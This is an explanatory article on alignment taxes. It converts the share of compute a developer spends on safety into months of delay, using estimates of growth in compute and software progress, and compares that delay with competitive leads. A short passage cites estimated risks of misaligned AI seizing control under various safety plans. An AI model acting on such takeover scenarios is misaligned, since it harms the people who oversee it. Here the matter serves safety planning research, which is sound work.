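# How many months an alignment tax costs when AI capabilities are growing fast

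## Alignment taxes, capability growth and leads

An alignment tax is what developers give up to build or run an AI system that reliably does what people intend, compared with an unaligned system of equal ability. They may give up money, researchers' time, performance or computing power ("compute"). Suppose an AI company uses 20% of its compute for safety work and 80% to make its models more capable. How much later does it reach a given capability than it would have without the safety work?

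The compute behind leading AI models grows several-fold each year, so a company that is a fifth short, and whose compute keeps growing at that pace, makes up the difference in about three to seven weeks. This is less than the natural guess that it falls two or three months further behind for every year it works. Whether the company keeps its lead despite the delay depends on how far ahead of its rivals it was at the start.

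### Origin of the term

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The *Alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists an earlier piece by Yudkowsky, from February 2017, on the development time that alignment adds.

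Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, through persuasion or agreements that bind a whole group. The other is to reduce it, by favouring algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

*Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the two extremes for the size of the tax. If the tax is zero, alignment doesn't reduce performance, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If the tax is total, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, and the choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. The entry places the likely size of the tax somewhere in between.

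### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated costs that earlier discussions had tended to run together.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. When OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, the resulting model, InstructGPT, scored lower on some standard tests of question answering and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Alignment training sometimes raises test scores, which makes the tax negative. Leike prefers to measure the tax by the extra compute that the aligned model needs at inference, when it is answering, to match the unaligned model's performance. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

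A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including staff, compute and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that this tax for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of the expense did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort, although in practice a larger model justifies a larger team.

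A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3, this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could do it in three months because it could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect similar savings for much stronger models, which will need new alignment techniques, especially for tasks whose results people struggle to judge.

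These taxes correspond fairly well to the earlier scheme in forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020). A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it sooner than rival systems, or not much later.

| Tax | What the developer gives up | What suffers | Example from OpenAI |
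|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability, or extra compute for each answer | Performance-competitiveness | InstructGPT's lower scores on some tests |
| Development | Money, staff time, compute | Cost-competitiveness | 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost |
| Time to deployment | Calendar time | Date-competitiveness | Nine months, later three |

The match is inexact in some cases. A developer that uses extra inference compute to recover lost performance has higher costs instead of worse performance. A developer that spends part of a limited compute budget on safety, as in the opening example, incurs a development tax, but the effect is a delay.

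How much a delay matters depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first AI system past some threshold improves itself so quickly that its owners gain control of the future. In that world, a project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses, even if its system costs half as much and is twice as capable. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI systems spread through the economy over several decades, and the ones with the best mix of price and performance win, so a 100-day delay hardly matters. Leike's concern about commercial markets is closer to this second case. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive there, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers easily. But Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research inside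 a company, since they have no customers to lose.

Months of delay, then, measure what a tax costs in a race. They are a poor measure of lost sales.

### Exponential growth and effective compute

*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make a model. This growth is exponential, meaning that compute multiplies by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. At this rate, it multiplies by 25 in two years, by 125 in three, by about 2.24 in six months (2.24 × 2.24 is roughly 5) and by about 1.14 in a month.

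The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to grow by a factor of 2. Finding it requires a logarithm, which is just the answer to a question about powers: to what power must one raise 5 to get some other number? To get 25 the power is 2, so growing 25-fold takes two years. To get 2 the power is about 0.43, and 0.43 of a year is 5.2 months. Calculators rarely have a key for powers of 5, but dividing one natural logarithm (written ln) by another gives the same result:

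doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 ≈ 5.2

Replacing the 2 in the formula with another growth factor gives the time that much growth takes. Growing tenfold takes a little over 17 months, and growing by a quarter, a factor of 1.25, takes about 1.7 months. By the same arithmetic, training compute grows by about 55% in the 100 days of Kokotajlo's example.

At a given growth rate, the time needed to increase compute depends only on the ratio of the new amount to the old. A company with a million chips and a company with ten thousand wait equally long for 25% more compute if both grow at the same rate. Doubling takes 5.2 months, so a sixteenfold increase, which is four doublings, takes only about 21 months.

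Besides adding compute, developers find better algorithms and training data, which let them reach an old level of capability with less compute. This is usually called algorithmic progress, though much of it may come from the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers combine compute and efficiency into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a year of better methods lets a developer match last year's model with a third of the compute. If the developer also has five times as much compute, its effective compute has grown by a factor of 15 (3 × 5).

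The calculation uses three values of this growth factor, G: 5 for compute alone, 15 if software adds a factor of 3 each year, and 50 if software adds a factor of 10. The corresponding doubling times are 5.2, 3.1 and 2.1 months. The evidence for the first value is much stronger than for the other two.

Effective compute is a simplification because it counts a better method as multiplying everyone's compute by the same factor. Epoch AI notes that some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones.

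### Shares and overheads

Writers on alignment taxes quote percentages freely and do not always say what they are percentages of. Take a company with 100 units of compute that gives 20 to safety and keeps 80 for capabilities. The compute share, s, is 20%. Now ask how much compute the company would need in order to pay for safety at the same rate and still have 100 units for capabilities. The answer is 125, because 80% of 125 is 100. It needs 25 extra units, so the compute overhead, t, is 25%. The same tax is 20% by one measure and 25% by the other. In general:

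t = s / (1 − s)  and  s = t / (1 + t)

The difference between share and overhead matters little for small taxes, since a 5% share is a 5.3% overhead, but it matters for large ones. A 50% share is a 100% overhead, because the company needs twice the compute to maintain the same capabilities, and a 90% share is a 900% overhead. As the share approaches 100%, the overhead grows without limit, which is LessWrong's total tax expressed in compute.

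Leike's percentages are overheads, as are those in Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024), where a 10% safety tax means that spending on safety equals 10% of spending on capabilities. Safety then takes 9.1% of a fixed budget.

The tax is easy to miscalculate. Leike, who set up the definition, considers a model that must produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks and keep the best, and he calls this a 40% tax. But the model would have produced one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so it produces only three extra. If producing two answers on every task counts as a 100% tax, three extra answers on a tenth of the tasks is a 30% tax.

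A high percentage tax can also add little to the total cost if it applies to a small base. Leike gives the example of alignment work, done by AI systems, that would cost 1% as much as developing a new model before any tax. A 1,000% tax on that work would raise its cost to 11% of the model's.

The tax can also change from one generation of models to the next. Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems that engineers solve once and can then handle with little effort, as error-correcting codes did for noisy signals, with problems such as computer security, where defences have to keep up with the technology. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman. A company that is comfortable with a 20% tax today may therefore face a different rate later.

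### Setting a tax against a lead

To compare an alignment tax of 20% of a compute budget with a three-month lead, one has to express the tax in months.

The lag is how many months later a developer reaches a capability than it would have without the tax. The lead is how many months before its nearest rival the developer reaches a capability. In the opening example the overhead is 25%, so at 5x growth the lag is 1.7 months, the time compute takes to grow by 25%. A company that would have led by three months still leads by 1.3 if its rival has no such overhead. The break-even tax is the one whose lag equals the lead the company would have had without it.

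People who plan for dangerous AI already measure the time available for safety work in months or years. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety strategies by political will and by this available time. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI systems seize control range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), which summarises a more detailed version of Plan C, assumes that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several of them. It still describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most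 likely outcome. When a lead is this short, a difference of a few weeks matters.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a similar company, a "rushed reasonable developer" that takes the risks seriously but has, say, a competitor one year behind. From here on, a "careful developer" means one that makes sacrifices for safety that some of its rivals do not. Not every developer with a lead is careful. Redwood Research also considers companies that act on safety mainly because staff or regulators press them to, and the size of their lead is a poor guide to how much they will sacrifice for safety.

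The same post also expresses a safety cost in time as a slowdown of everything the developer does, including labour. A company that works at 80% of its normal speed needs 15 months to make 12 months' progress, and it loses another three months over the next 12 months' worth. By contrast, a company that diverts a fifth of its compute, as in the opening example, has less compute for capabilities, but that compute can keep growing as fast as before, and the lag then stays at 1.7 months. If the diversion also slows that growth, the lag gets longer every year.

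The full calculation goes in this order:

1. Choose a growth factor for effective compute.
2. Convert the share of compute that goes to safety into months of lag.
3. Do the same for any loss of performance, which first requires knowing how fast performance improves over time.
4. Add calendar delays from safety testing and postponed releases, counting only the time that holds the developer back.
5. Adjust the result if growth is likely to slow down or speed up.
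6. Measure the leads that real developers have had, and check the conversion against them.
7. Compare lag with lead to find the largest tax a careful developer could pay and still be first.

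## Choosing a growth rate

The growth factor G combines growth in training compute with improvements in software. Most measurements of compute growth fall between 4x and 5x a year. Estimates of software improvement range from about 1.3x to about 60x a year, partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each one. It plots the logarithm of that number against the model's release date. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the yearly growth factor.

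In 2024, Epoch AI applied this method to several groups of models and recommended a figure of 4–5x a year. Compute for notable models (those with many citations, wide use, record results or historical importance) had grown 4.1x a year since 2010. For models among the ten largest at their release, the rate was 5.3x over the whole period but about 4.2x after 2018. Compute for language models as a whole had grown 9.5x a year since 2017, which Epoch AI attributed to their low starting point. After the largest language models caught up with the rest of AI around 2020, their compute grew about 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

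An alignment tax falls on a single company, so growth within companies matters more than growth across the field. The largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind grew about 5x a year, and Meta's grew about 7x. The intervals around these estimates were wide (3x to 10x for OpenAI).

The growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports this range. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. If training compute had grown 4x a year from then, the largest model by March 2023 would have taken 1 × 10²⁵ operations. At 5x a year, it would have taken 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2 × 10²⁵.

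The current figure, from the November 2026 dashboard, is 5x a year since 2020 for the five largest language models at each date. Their compute has grown about 10,000-fold in that time. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year, which means compute doubles every 4.6 to 6 months. This uncertainty hardly matters for a delay of a few weeks.

The most recent part of the trend is less certain. Epoch AI warns in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models, whose developers keep the details private, is thin after early 2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 4.3x a year, which is inside the interval but below the headline figure.

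Developers have achieved this growth by using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has grown 1.7x a year, the length of the run 1.5x and the speed of each chip 1.4x. Multiplying these gives about 3.6x, which is below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly because many models lack one or more of the three figures. For the models with all three, the product is 4.3x.

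### Why compute growth may slow

Training runs can't keep getting longer. A developer that starts a run is committed to the methods, and largely to the chips, available at the time. Past a certain length, the developer would finish sooner by waiting and starting with better ones. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Since 2020, longer runs have contributed about 1.4x a year to growth. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would drop from 5x to about 3.6x a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster.

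Adding compute takes longer as clusters grow. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a new data centre usually takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. Investors want to see returns at one scale before they pay for the next, so longer projects slow the growth of compute. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

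The estimate covers all of a company's compute, but training uses only part of it. Epoch AI thought companies might keep training compute growing 5x a year for one or two more years, until 2026 or 2027, by giving training a larger share. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but that was exceptional, and the November 2026 dashboard still lists about two years for a gigawatt-scale site.

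Training compute can't outgrow chip production forever. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, after growing roughly 6x in 2023. The leading companies can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 4x while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of that year. If they started from 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. At 2.5x a year, their compute would double every nine months.

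Spending has not collapsed yet. Compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. Chip buyers have also been getting about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, although the price of renting chips rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. On its dashboard, Epoch AI expects the trends behind AI progress to continue through 2030, which looks optimistic given its own work on lead times and chip supply. For a delay of a month or two, though, the relevant growth rate is the one over the next few months, and 5x remains the best single figure for that.

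### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers mostly estimate how much methods have improved since 2020 from models that already exist, because the ideal experiment, training a model with 2020 methods and 2026 compute, would be very expensive and produce a poor model. Some pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how quickly the compute needed falls. Others assume an equation that links performance to compute and date, and fit it to many models at once.

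The best-known estimate comes mainly from the equation method. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI analyzed how well 231 language models, dating back to 2012, predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8x improvement a year, which people usually round to 3x. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3x down to 1.8x a year.

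The figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Epoch AI reports in its guide to software progress that the interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x when the researchers recalculated it with updated data. Compute and methods improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. The equation also assumes that every company has equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly bias the result in either direction, though he and two coauthors later also estimated 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

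Ho's study also covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers later teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem before answering. Post-training has contributed a great deal since 2024. Ho and a coauthor estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the compute. That was a single jump, and nobody knows how to convert it into a yearly rate.

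### Software gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got a different picture from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Combined with the switch to Transformers from an older design, the LSTM, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

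A factor of 7.9 is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for roughly the same decade. Most of the difference appeared only as the models grew. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023, they estimated that the move to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6.

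The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of that gain, and both became more valuable as developers added compute. The obvious weakness in the evidence is that the largest networks in the scaling experiments had under 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the researchers had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude.

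Their result affects the choice of G because, if a method helps more at larger scale, some of what looks like software progress arrives only because developers keep adding compute. A company that diverts a fifth of its compute to safety loses part of that software gain too, and recovers it when its compute catches up. If all software progress worked this way, the right value of G would be 5, the growth rate of compute alone, and the lag would stay at 1.7 months whether measured software progress was 3x or 10x a year.

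The measured rate also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as developers scale them up, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2x. A company estimating the delay from an alignment tax today needs to know what its current methods, rather than LSTMs, would have done with the compute it gave up.

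Studies of small models find slower progress. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest's records and earlier data on GPT-2 to estimate progress of about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, with model size and training data held constant. Including gains from better data raises this to about 2.2x. Some entries rely on tricks that won't work in larger models, which inflates the estimate, but fixing the model size excludes gains that depend on scale, which lowers it.

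Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han reached a similar figure in a September 2026 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast. They trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 over the period, better designs by a factor of 3.7, and the two together by 1.57x a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is lower than 3x. Their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, and their datasets mostly came from the same crawl of the web. The experiment also left out training material written by paid experts or generated by AI, both of which leading companies use.

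Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), estimates a still lower rate of about 1.3x a year, but only for improvements to the core learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks these have added up to less than 10x since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction. The estimate also leaves out better data, reasoning and the ability to handle long texts, which Byrnes considers important but hard to express as a steady yearly multiplier.

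Byrnes also warns that multiplying compute growth by software growth can count the same improvement twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and, because they are harder to coordinate, the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, they may record a 1.5x software gain, even though the compute trend already counted the new chips at full value. Byrnes suspects that such double-counting explains part of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that software improves about 4x a year. Byrnes has no experience training language models and admits to finding it odd to correct Amodei on the subject, but the arithmetical point does not depend on that experience.

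### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Some of the highest estimates measure catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat a capability after somebody has demonstrated it. Frontier progress is the improvement in methods that lets the leading developer reach new capabilities with less compute than it would otherwise need.

Catch-up can be much faster because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which preserved 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires someone to train the larger model first, so it does little for a company trying to reach a capability before anyone else. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and they sometimes know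 how the leader achieved it.

Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate is mostly about catch-up. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least training compute that had so far been enough to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. That compute fell by a median of 16x a year across the scores, and by a weighted average of nearly 60x. Epoch AI lists the median alongside Scher's overall guess of 20x, which has an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

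The method is fragile because each line passes through only a handful of models. At one score level, it gives a rate of about 30,000x a year. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 240-million-fold improvement if repeated every month for a year. Progress was clearly not that fast, since OpenAI already had good methods a month earlier and xAI had used more compute than OpenAI needed.

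Leaving out Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 keeps the median at 16x and lowers the weighted average only from 57x to 44x. Critics suspected these two models most of inflating the result, because when the first model to reach a score uses far more compute than necessary, the next one looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. Two other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train models with benchmarks in mind, so scores may rise faster than general ability. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Both make catch-up look faster than it is. Even so, a critic who raised these points agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in a year.

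In the February 2026 guide for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is now that software progress across all of training, including post-training, runs at about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That is higher than the well-known 3x figure, but several results are consistent with it. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many benchmarks, and obtained 6x with their main method and 10x and 20x with two others. Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at 3x a year, without giving its reasoning, and multiplying that by 3x for pretraining gives 9x.

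Other evidence fits 10x less well. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress at 10x a year implies a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency between two models with broadly similar designs. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms produced such a gain and suspects that better data and greater scale explain most of it. A comparison of GPT-3 with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute and did far better on a test of general knowledge, gives only 2–5x a year. The guide supports 10x, but only as one well-informed researcher's guess, which Ho warns could change from one day to the next. Several of the estimates behind it include catch-up by followers, so for a leading company 10x is more likely to be too high than too low.

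A leader slowed by an alignment tax can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so its lag depends on frontier progress. How quickly followers close in depends on catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to repeat the leader's result falls. A follower that never has more than a tenth of the compute the leader used needs about 25 months to repeat the result if the compute needed falls 3x a year, and about 10 months if it falls 16x a year.

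Using the catch-up rate for the leader would understate the delay from an alignment tax. With 5x a year from compute and 20x from software, effective compute would double every 1.8 months, and any given tax would seem to delay the leader by about a third as many months as it does with compute alone. A careful company that has already lost its lead can learn from its rival's model like any other follower, so the frontier rate may overstate how long it takes to match that rival.

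### The three growth cases

Each of the three values of G rests on a different assumption about software.

| Growth factor G | Software gain per year | What the case assumes | Months to double effective compute | Months to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Methods stand still, or improve only in ways that pay off through added compute | 5.2 | 17 |
| 15 | 3x | Ho's 2024 rate for pretraining holds for leading companies | 3.1 | 10 |
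| 50 | 10x | Ho's 2026 guess for all of training holds for leading companies | 2.1 | 7 |

Of these cases, G = 5 gives the longest delays, and it relies only on the compute trend. It is a sensible choice for anyone who wants to avoid understating the delay from safety work. Delays could be even longer if compute growth fell below 5x.

Setting G at 15 assumes that software improves by 3x a year regardless of how much compute the company diverts. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a company's methods may improve more slowly if it takes compute from their experiments or moves the researchers to safety work. Estimates from small-scale experiments, at 1.6x to 2.2x a year, would put G at about 8 to 11, between this case and compute alone. But those experiments leave out most post-training and much of the data work inside leading companies, so 15 is a reasonable middle value.

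The G = 50 case requires post-training to keep delivering large gains, or AI systems to speed up AI research. Those gains must also help the leading company as much as the ones behind it. Of the three cases, this one has the weakest support as a description of a leader, but the estimates don't rule it out.

The choice of growth rate matters less than the spread of estimates suggests. Delay is inversely proportional to the logarithm of G, so raising G tenfold, from 5 to 50, divides any delay by only 2.4. If compute grows 5x a year, the widened interval around Ho's 2024 estimate of software growth, 1.5x to 64x a year, gives doubling times of 4.1 to 1.4 months.

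## Converting a share of compute into months

We can convert an alignment tax into months by comparing two companies with the same chips, methods and growth rate. One spends all its compute on capabilities and has effective compute C. The other spends a share s on safety, which leaves it (1 − s) × C for capabilities. The delay is the time the second company needs to reach C.

Effective compute multiplies by G in a year, so after m months it has multiplied by G raised to the power m/12. The taxed company reaches C when this growth has made up for what it gave to safety:

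(1 − s) × C × G^(m/12) = C

C appears on both sides and cancels, which is why the company's size makes no difference. Dividing by 1 − s leaves G^(m/12) = 1/(1 − s). Taking the natural logarithm of each side brings the exponent down, so that (m/12) × ln G = ln(1/(1 − s)). Rearranging gives the lag:

lag in months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln G

If alignment takes 20% of compute and training compute grows 5x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the lag is 12 × ln 1.25 / ln 5, or about 1.7 months.

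If someone quotes the tax as an overhead, t, the formula is simpler, because 1/(1 − s) equals 1 + t:

lag in months = 12 × ln(1 + t) / ln G

At G = 5, a 50% share costs 5.2 months, but a 50% overhead costs only 3.0.

The lag also stays the same over time. Suppose the untaxed company starts with 100 units of effective compute and the taxed one with 80. If both grow 5x a year, they have 500 and 400 after one year, and 2,500 and 2,000 after two. The gap grows from 20 units to 500, but at each date the taxed company needs 1.7 months of growth to reach the untaxed company's current level.

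### Lags for light and heavy taxes

| Compute share (s) | Same tax as an overhead (t) | Lag at G = 5 | Lag at G = 15 | Lag at G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.3 days | 1.4 days | 0.9 days |
| 5% | 5.3% | 12 days | 7 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 11% | 0.79 months | 0.47 months | 0.32 months |
| 20% | 25% | 1.7 months | 1.0 months | 0.7 months |
| 50% | 100% | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
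| 90% | 900% | 17 months | 10 months | 7 months |

Small taxes cause delays of days or weeks. When the share s is a few percent, ln(1/(1 − s)) is almost equal to s, so each percentage point adds a little over two days of delay at G = 5 and about one day at G = 50. A late delivery of chips could easily delay a company for longer.

The shortcut fails for large taxes, because each additional percentage point of the budget is a larger fraction of the compute that remains. Raising the share from zero to 10% adds 0.79 months of delay at G = 5. Raising it from 80% to 90% takes the same amount of compute but adds 5.2 months, because it halves what is left for capability work.

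The lags from separate taxes add up. If one safety measure takes 10% of the compute and another takes 10% of what remains, the total lag is about 1.6 months at G = 5.

The table also shows that the same percentage sets the company back fewer months when growth is faster. A 20% share leaves the company with 80% of the effective compute it would have had, whatever the growth rate. Faster growth shortens the delay in the same way that a runner 100 metres behind is fewer seconds behind if everyone runs faster. A month at G = 50 contains as much growth as 2.4 months at G = 5, so the same gap in compute corresponds to fewer months.

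Faster growth doesn't necessarily make the company safer from its rivals either. If a rival has half the company's effective compute and grows at the same rate, the company leads by 5.2 months at G = 5 and 2.1 months at G = 50. A 20% tax uses up about a third of that lead in both cases. Fast growth helps a careful developer only if its lead is a set number of months, determined by something other than compute, such as a well-kept secret.

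### From a 1% overhead to 25 orders of magnitude

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, the AI safety researcher Vivek Hebbar sorted possible alignment taxes into regimes by size. In the central regime, developers can build an aligned general AI with a compute overhead of between 1% and 100x, and several of them go on competing. At G = 5, the 1% overhead costs about 2 days and the 100x overhead costs 34 months. At G = 50, they cost about one day and 14 months. A developer could ignore the delay at the low end of this range, but at the high end, with G = 5, it would be almost three years behind on compute growth alone. Knowing only that the tax falls in this regime therefore doesn't help much in estimating the delay.

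Hebbar also describes a regime in which the overhead is below 0.001% and nobody needs to worry about it. The formula gives a delay of about three minutes for an overhead of 0.001%.

In another regime, people know how to build an aligned system, but it takes 2 to 25 orders of magnitude more compute than an unaligned one. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the lower end is the same 100x, or 34 months. The upper end comes to 36 years at G = 5 and 15 years at G = 50. The arithmetic for the upper end is correct, but the results are useless in practice because no trend in compute will continue that far. A training run 25 orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's would take 5 × 10⁵¹ operations. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s, would need close to 10²² years to finish it.

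Hebbar classifies this regime as "alignment isn't solved", which seems right. A developer facing such an overhead would look for a method with less overhead instead of waiting for more chips, and the time that takes depends on research, which the formula doesn't model. Even the 34-month figure is shaky, since it assumes compute will keep growing fivefold a year for almost three more years. The conversion is most trustworthy for lags of a few months.

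### Where the safety compute comes from

In the formula, s is the fraction of compute that capability work loses. This can differ a lot from the fraction that safety work gains, because AI companies use compute for several things. They use it for final training runs, which produce the models they release, and for the research before those runs, such as experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models they never release. They also use it to run finished models for customers, which is most of what they count as inference.

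Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, including final training runs, and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors by September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, and it derived the inference figure from reported revenue and profit margins. OpenAI's split between R&D and inference had become roughly even by 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

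Suppose a company splits its compute evenly between R&D and customers, then gives 20% of the total to safety. If R&D and customers each lose a fifth of their compute, the lag at G = 5 is 1.7 months. If the company takes the full 20% from R&D, capability research loses 40% of its compute and the lag is 3.8 months. If it takes the full 20% from customers, the lag is zero, at least at first.

Economist Li Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The company in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Suppose it wants to triple its safety share to 15%. If the extra ten percentage points come from serving customers, the company reaches new capabilities on the same dates as before. If they come from capability research, that research loses a fifth of its compute, which the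 formula converts to a delay of 1.7 months at G = 5.

In Gan's model, whether customers are the better source of compute depends on how much they would gain from the company finishing its frontier work sooner. The model also takes the company's stock of compute as given. In practice, a company that serves fewer customers earns less and may buy fewer chips the next year, so taking compute from customers could postpone some of the delay rather than avoid it.

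A company can also slow itself down without doing any more safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can check whether they are keeping to an agreed slowdown. In their hypothetical example, a company cuts capability work from 66% of its compute to 20%, a 70% reduction, and most of the rest, 51% of the total, goes to customers. This would delay capabilities by 8.9 months at G = 5 and 3.7 months at G = 50.

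### Training runs and experiments

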